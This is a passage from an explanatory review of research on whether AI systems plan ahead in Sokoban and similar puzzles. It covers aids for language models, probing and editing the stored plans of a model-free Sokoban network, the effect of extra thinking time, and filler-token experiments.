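Zhang and colleagues mention that lmgame-Bench, another game test, reported gains on other tasks from training on Sokoban and Tetris. These gains are encouraging, but even success on unseen levels may come from learning simple rules, such as avoiding corners and walls. To test for lookahead, the new levels should have more boxes than the training levels and include losses that those rules don't prevent, such as boxes blocking each other.

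### Reading, rules or search?

The aids point to different missing abilities in different models:

| Aid | What improved | What still went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training on board reading (Zhang and colleagues) | Moves, tracking and solved levels from images | Fatal pushes |
| Corrected examples (Kumar and Cohen) | Legal moves in every puzzle | Many legal Sokoban plans missed the goal |
| A conventional solver (*SokoBench*) | Accuracy on corridors, modestly | Wrong descriptions of the map |
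| Tree search (Wang and colleagues) | First choices and final answers | Loops and stopping too soon |

The evidence that models read the board poorly is the most convincing, because the researchers could change that part of the model and leave the rest alone. The evidence that models lack the rules is nearly as good in Blocksworld but weaker in Sokoban, where the examples also contained planning hints. The best evidence that added search helps comes from questions about linked facts, and it may not carry over to these puzzles.

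None of these experiments added search or training to GPT-6.1 or Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose losses in interactive Sokoban nearly all came from fatal pushes. The earlier idea of showing a model the position after a push could be applied during play, with a program showing these models the board that each available push would produce before they choose one. If this prevented most losses, the models' main trouble was predicting the result of a push. If most losses continued, the models were probably misjudging positions they could see.

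## Checking behaviour against a Sokoban network whose plans can be read

Most of the tests so far infer lookahead from a model's moves, which is hard to check without seeing the model's plan. Researchers can read the plans of one small neural network that plays Sokoban. They have found where it stores the pushes it plans to make, and changing them usually changes how it plays. If a behavioural test gives the wrong result for this network, its results for language models are less trustworthy.

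Researchers trained the network only to play Sokoban. It is not a language model, so it can't show how GPT-6.1 chooses a push.

### Learning Sokoban by trial and error

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) introduced this type of network at DeepMind in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. The network receives a picture of the board and moves up, down, left or right. During training it earned 10 points for solving a level and one for each box on a goal, and it lost a small amount for every move. "Model-free" means that nobody gave it a program for predicting the results of moves, or a search procedure that could use one.

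The training levels had four boxes in a room of at most 8 by 8 squares. After about a billion moves of practice, the network solved 99% of new levels of the same kind. Its memory is laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for each square. Three layers update this memory three times before every move, and it carries over to the next move.

Guez and colleagues used only behaviour to judge whether their network planned. They expected a planner to handle new layouts, learn from fairly little data and do better with extra computing time, and the network did all three. But a large collection of learned rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour, so later researchers examined the network's internals.

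### Reading the planned pushes

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network of the same type and read its memory with linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from a network's internal numbers. For each square, one probe predicted whether the player would later push a box off it, and in which direction. On the small board from the first section, the correct predictions for the winning plan would be:

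```
######
#.<< #
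## ^ #
###  #
######
```

The box goes up from its starting square and then left twice. If the network were about to make the fatal greedy push, the starting square would have a left arrow instead.

Probes given the network's memory did far better than probes given only the board. Each probe used the numbers for a single square and had only 160 weights, so it is very unlikely to have computed the solution itself.

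The plans extend many moves ahead. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested their own copy of the network on hard levels. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box pushes 50 moves before they happened. For comparison, the median solution to an ordinary training level takes 30 moves. They excluded the first five moves of each game, when the plan was still forming.

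### Changing the stored plan

A probe may find information that the network never uses, so both teams also edited the network's memory. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's signal for "never" to squares on the short route and a direction signal at the start of the long one.

After edits to the player's planned walking route, the network solved the level the long way in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer. Edits to a box's planned route worked in 56% to 81% of attempts. Random edits of similar size worked 28% to 34% of the time for walking routes and 4% to 32% for box routes.

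In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test in which they changed individual predictions on ordinary difficult levels. The prediction score below penalizes both missed events and false alarms. The last column counts an edit as successful if the network followed any of the alternatives the researchers tried.

| What the probe predicts | Prediction score | Edits that changed the move as intended | Success with any alternative |
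|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the player | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which goal comes next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The third row shows why accurate prediction isn't enough to establish that the network uses the information a probe finds. The probe usually predicted which box the network would push next, but changing that information hardly affected play.

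Edits to a box's direction often failed when the new push would obviously have trapped the box. The network may check for such dead ends separately, but the researchers also suggest that the rest of its memory still contained the old plan, which conflicted with the edit.

### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (ICLR 2026) that the plan can be read without a probe. The network's memory consists of 96 grids, called channels, and 59 of them hold future moves. In a channel for pushes to the right, for example, a high value on a square means that a box there will go right.

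The network builds a box's route in roughly this way:

1. It marks squares next to the boxes and goals.
2. It extends these marks one square at a time, forward from the box and backward from the goal. Straight lines get a stronger signal than turns.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. These spread back along a blocked route and erase it, which lets a weaker alternative grow.
4. Where two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

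Some channels represent pushes due within about ten moves, while others represent later ones. This lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times.

The researchers tested the third step on a level where a route traced back from the goal had run into a wall. Normally, negative values erased the last part of the route and the network found another way. When they made the values at the wall positive, the planned route went straight through it. They repeated the test on 512 levels, choosing moments when part of a plan had faded next to a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the fading 85.1% of the time in the channels for later moves and 48.9% in the channels for the next few moves, where negative values also have other uses.

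Clearing what the 59 channels had carried over from earlier moves cut the network's solve rate by 57.6%, while clearing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Directly editing the box channels redirected the network 86.3% of the time. These results, along with similar structures in four more networks trained from scratch, are strong evidence that the network acts on a stored plan.

It is less clear whether the network searches in the usual sense, by comparing complete plans and choosing the best. In the 2024 study, the researchers looked for a stored value for each plan and found none, though they had low confidence in this result. In the later paper, they gave the network two unfinished routes of 13 and 7 squares, each two squares short of the goal, and it chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter one. So the network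 usually takes short routes because it finishes them first. Someone who saw only its moves might wrongly conclude that it compares route lengths.

The explanation covers how the network finds a route for a box, but not yet how it decides when to switch between boxes. Because pushing boxes in the wrong order can make a level unsolvable, this gap means that nobody fully understands how the network avoids fatal moves.

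### A planner that collapses on large levels

The network also shows that a sudden failure on larger puzzles need not mean that a player can't plan. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues adapted the network to larger boards and tested it on long zigzag levels. It solved the levels at every size up to 15 by 15 and failed at every larger size, however much extra thinking time it had.

The later paper traced this failure to the values representing a route, which fade as the route gets longer. The network already had a suitable procedure, and multiplying the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2 let it solve zigzags up to 25 by 25.

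This behaviour looks much like the collapse that Shojaee and colleagues reported in reasoning models. Language models may fail for different reasons, but a collapse at a certain puzzle size is poor evidence by itself that a system has no way of planning.

### Extra time before the first move

Guez and colleagues tested whether extra computation before the first move improves performance. At the start of a level, they gave the network the same board for up to ten extra steps, during which it updated its memory without moving. This raised its success rate on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. A simpler network with memory did not improve.

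In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found that six extra steps improved the network's performance by 4.7%, and that performance declined slightly beyond 16 extra steps. The gain came partly from avoiding greedy pushes. On levels the network solved only with the six extra steps, running it without them led it to push the first box onto a goal about four moves too early.

Bush and colleagues also held the network still for five steps in 1,000 games, and the plan they read from it steadily became a better match for what it later did. Among copies of the network saved during training, those with more readable plans tended to gain more from thinking time, so this behavioural test does seem to track internal planning here. But many abilities improve together during training, so the correlation would be weak evidence without the editing experiments.

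A lack of improvement with extra thinking time is much weaker evidence about planning. On medium-difficulty levels, the benefit of extra time declined slowly late in training, even though the network was solving more levels. The researchers suspect that it had become better at taking time when it needed it. They also found that a ResNet, which has no memory between moves, stored a plan that affected its moves. Extra time can't help a ResNet, so the thinking-time test would miss its planning.

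### Walking in circles to gain time

The original network had no way to wait, so it learned to sometimes walk in a circle instead, returning to where it started without touching a box, even though every move lowered its score. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium-difficulty levels, most of them starting within the first five moves.

Several results suggest that the network uses most cycles to continue planning:

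- Its plans were worse than usual when a cycle began, and they improved about 60% faster during cycles than at other times.
- Six forced thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles.
- When the researchers replaced a cycle with a pause of the same length, the network then made the same moves for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.
- Networks trained with a cheaper "wait" action used it in place of many of the cycles.

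A tester who counted only wasted moves would mistake this circling for bad play. But the network also walks in circles until time runs out once a level is lost, so the same behaviour can have opposite meanings. Replacing the circles with pauses helps to tell the two cases apart. The language models that went in circles in Su and colleagues' Tower of Hanoi test might also have been using the extra moves, but nothing in the results suggests that these moves helped.

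### Extra computation in a language model

Giving a reasoning model more room to think is a less specific test of lookahead. The model could score higher because it used the extra text to look ahead, but also because it recounted the squares and corrected a misreading, or recalled a rule about corners.

Adding filler text is closer to making the Sokoban network wait. The researcher adds dots or numbers unrelated to the problem, so the model does more computation without writing any reasoning. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), 50 counting tokens after the question raised Kimi K2's accuracy from 27.3% to 35.6% on problems that required adding two recalled numbers, and 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's from 21.1% to 24.1%. Filler before the question didn't help, as expected if the model used the filler to work on the problem.

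The effect is not reliable. *Think Fast* (2026) added up to 1,000 numbers to questions for newer models and found no overall benefit, while repeating the question once helped some of them slightly. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that using Fibonacci numbers as filler raised accuracy on four-digit multiplication by 1.5%, but lists of words such as animals or colors reduced it almost to zero. Some fillers apparently changed how the model responded instead of just giving it more time.

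A Sokoban version could use the matched levels proposed earlier, where the same tempting push is fatal on one board and safe on the other. If filler helped mainly on the fatal boards, a written reminder of the rules couldn't explain the improvement. The model might still have recalled a rule internally, so this result would be weaker evidence than finding the plan and changing it.

### Plans inside language models

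No published study appears to have found a stored plan in a language model playing Blocksworld, Tower of Hanoi or Sokoban and then changed the plan to see whether the moves changed too. The closest is *Unlocking the Future* (Men, Cao and colleagues, 2024), which studied two small models trained on Blocksworld. Its probes could partly predict later steps, but the researchers never edited those predictions. They only hid earlier steps from the models, which made later choices worse. A greedy player would also do worse without a record of where it had put the blocks, so the evidence that these models act on a stored plan is only correlational.

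A method from another board game could be a useful start. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) used pairs of boards that differed in the position of one piece and had different best moves. The researchers copied some of the model's internal values from its run on one board into its run on the other and checked which move it chose. In Sokoban, a pair could differ by one wall square that changes which first push is right.

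That would show which internal values determine the next push, but the model might still be choosing one push at a time. To test for a plan, researchers would have to change a push stored for several moves later, without changing the next move, and see whether the model eventually made the new push. They would need access to the model's internal values, which the companies behind GPT-6.1 and Gemini do not give most outside researchers.
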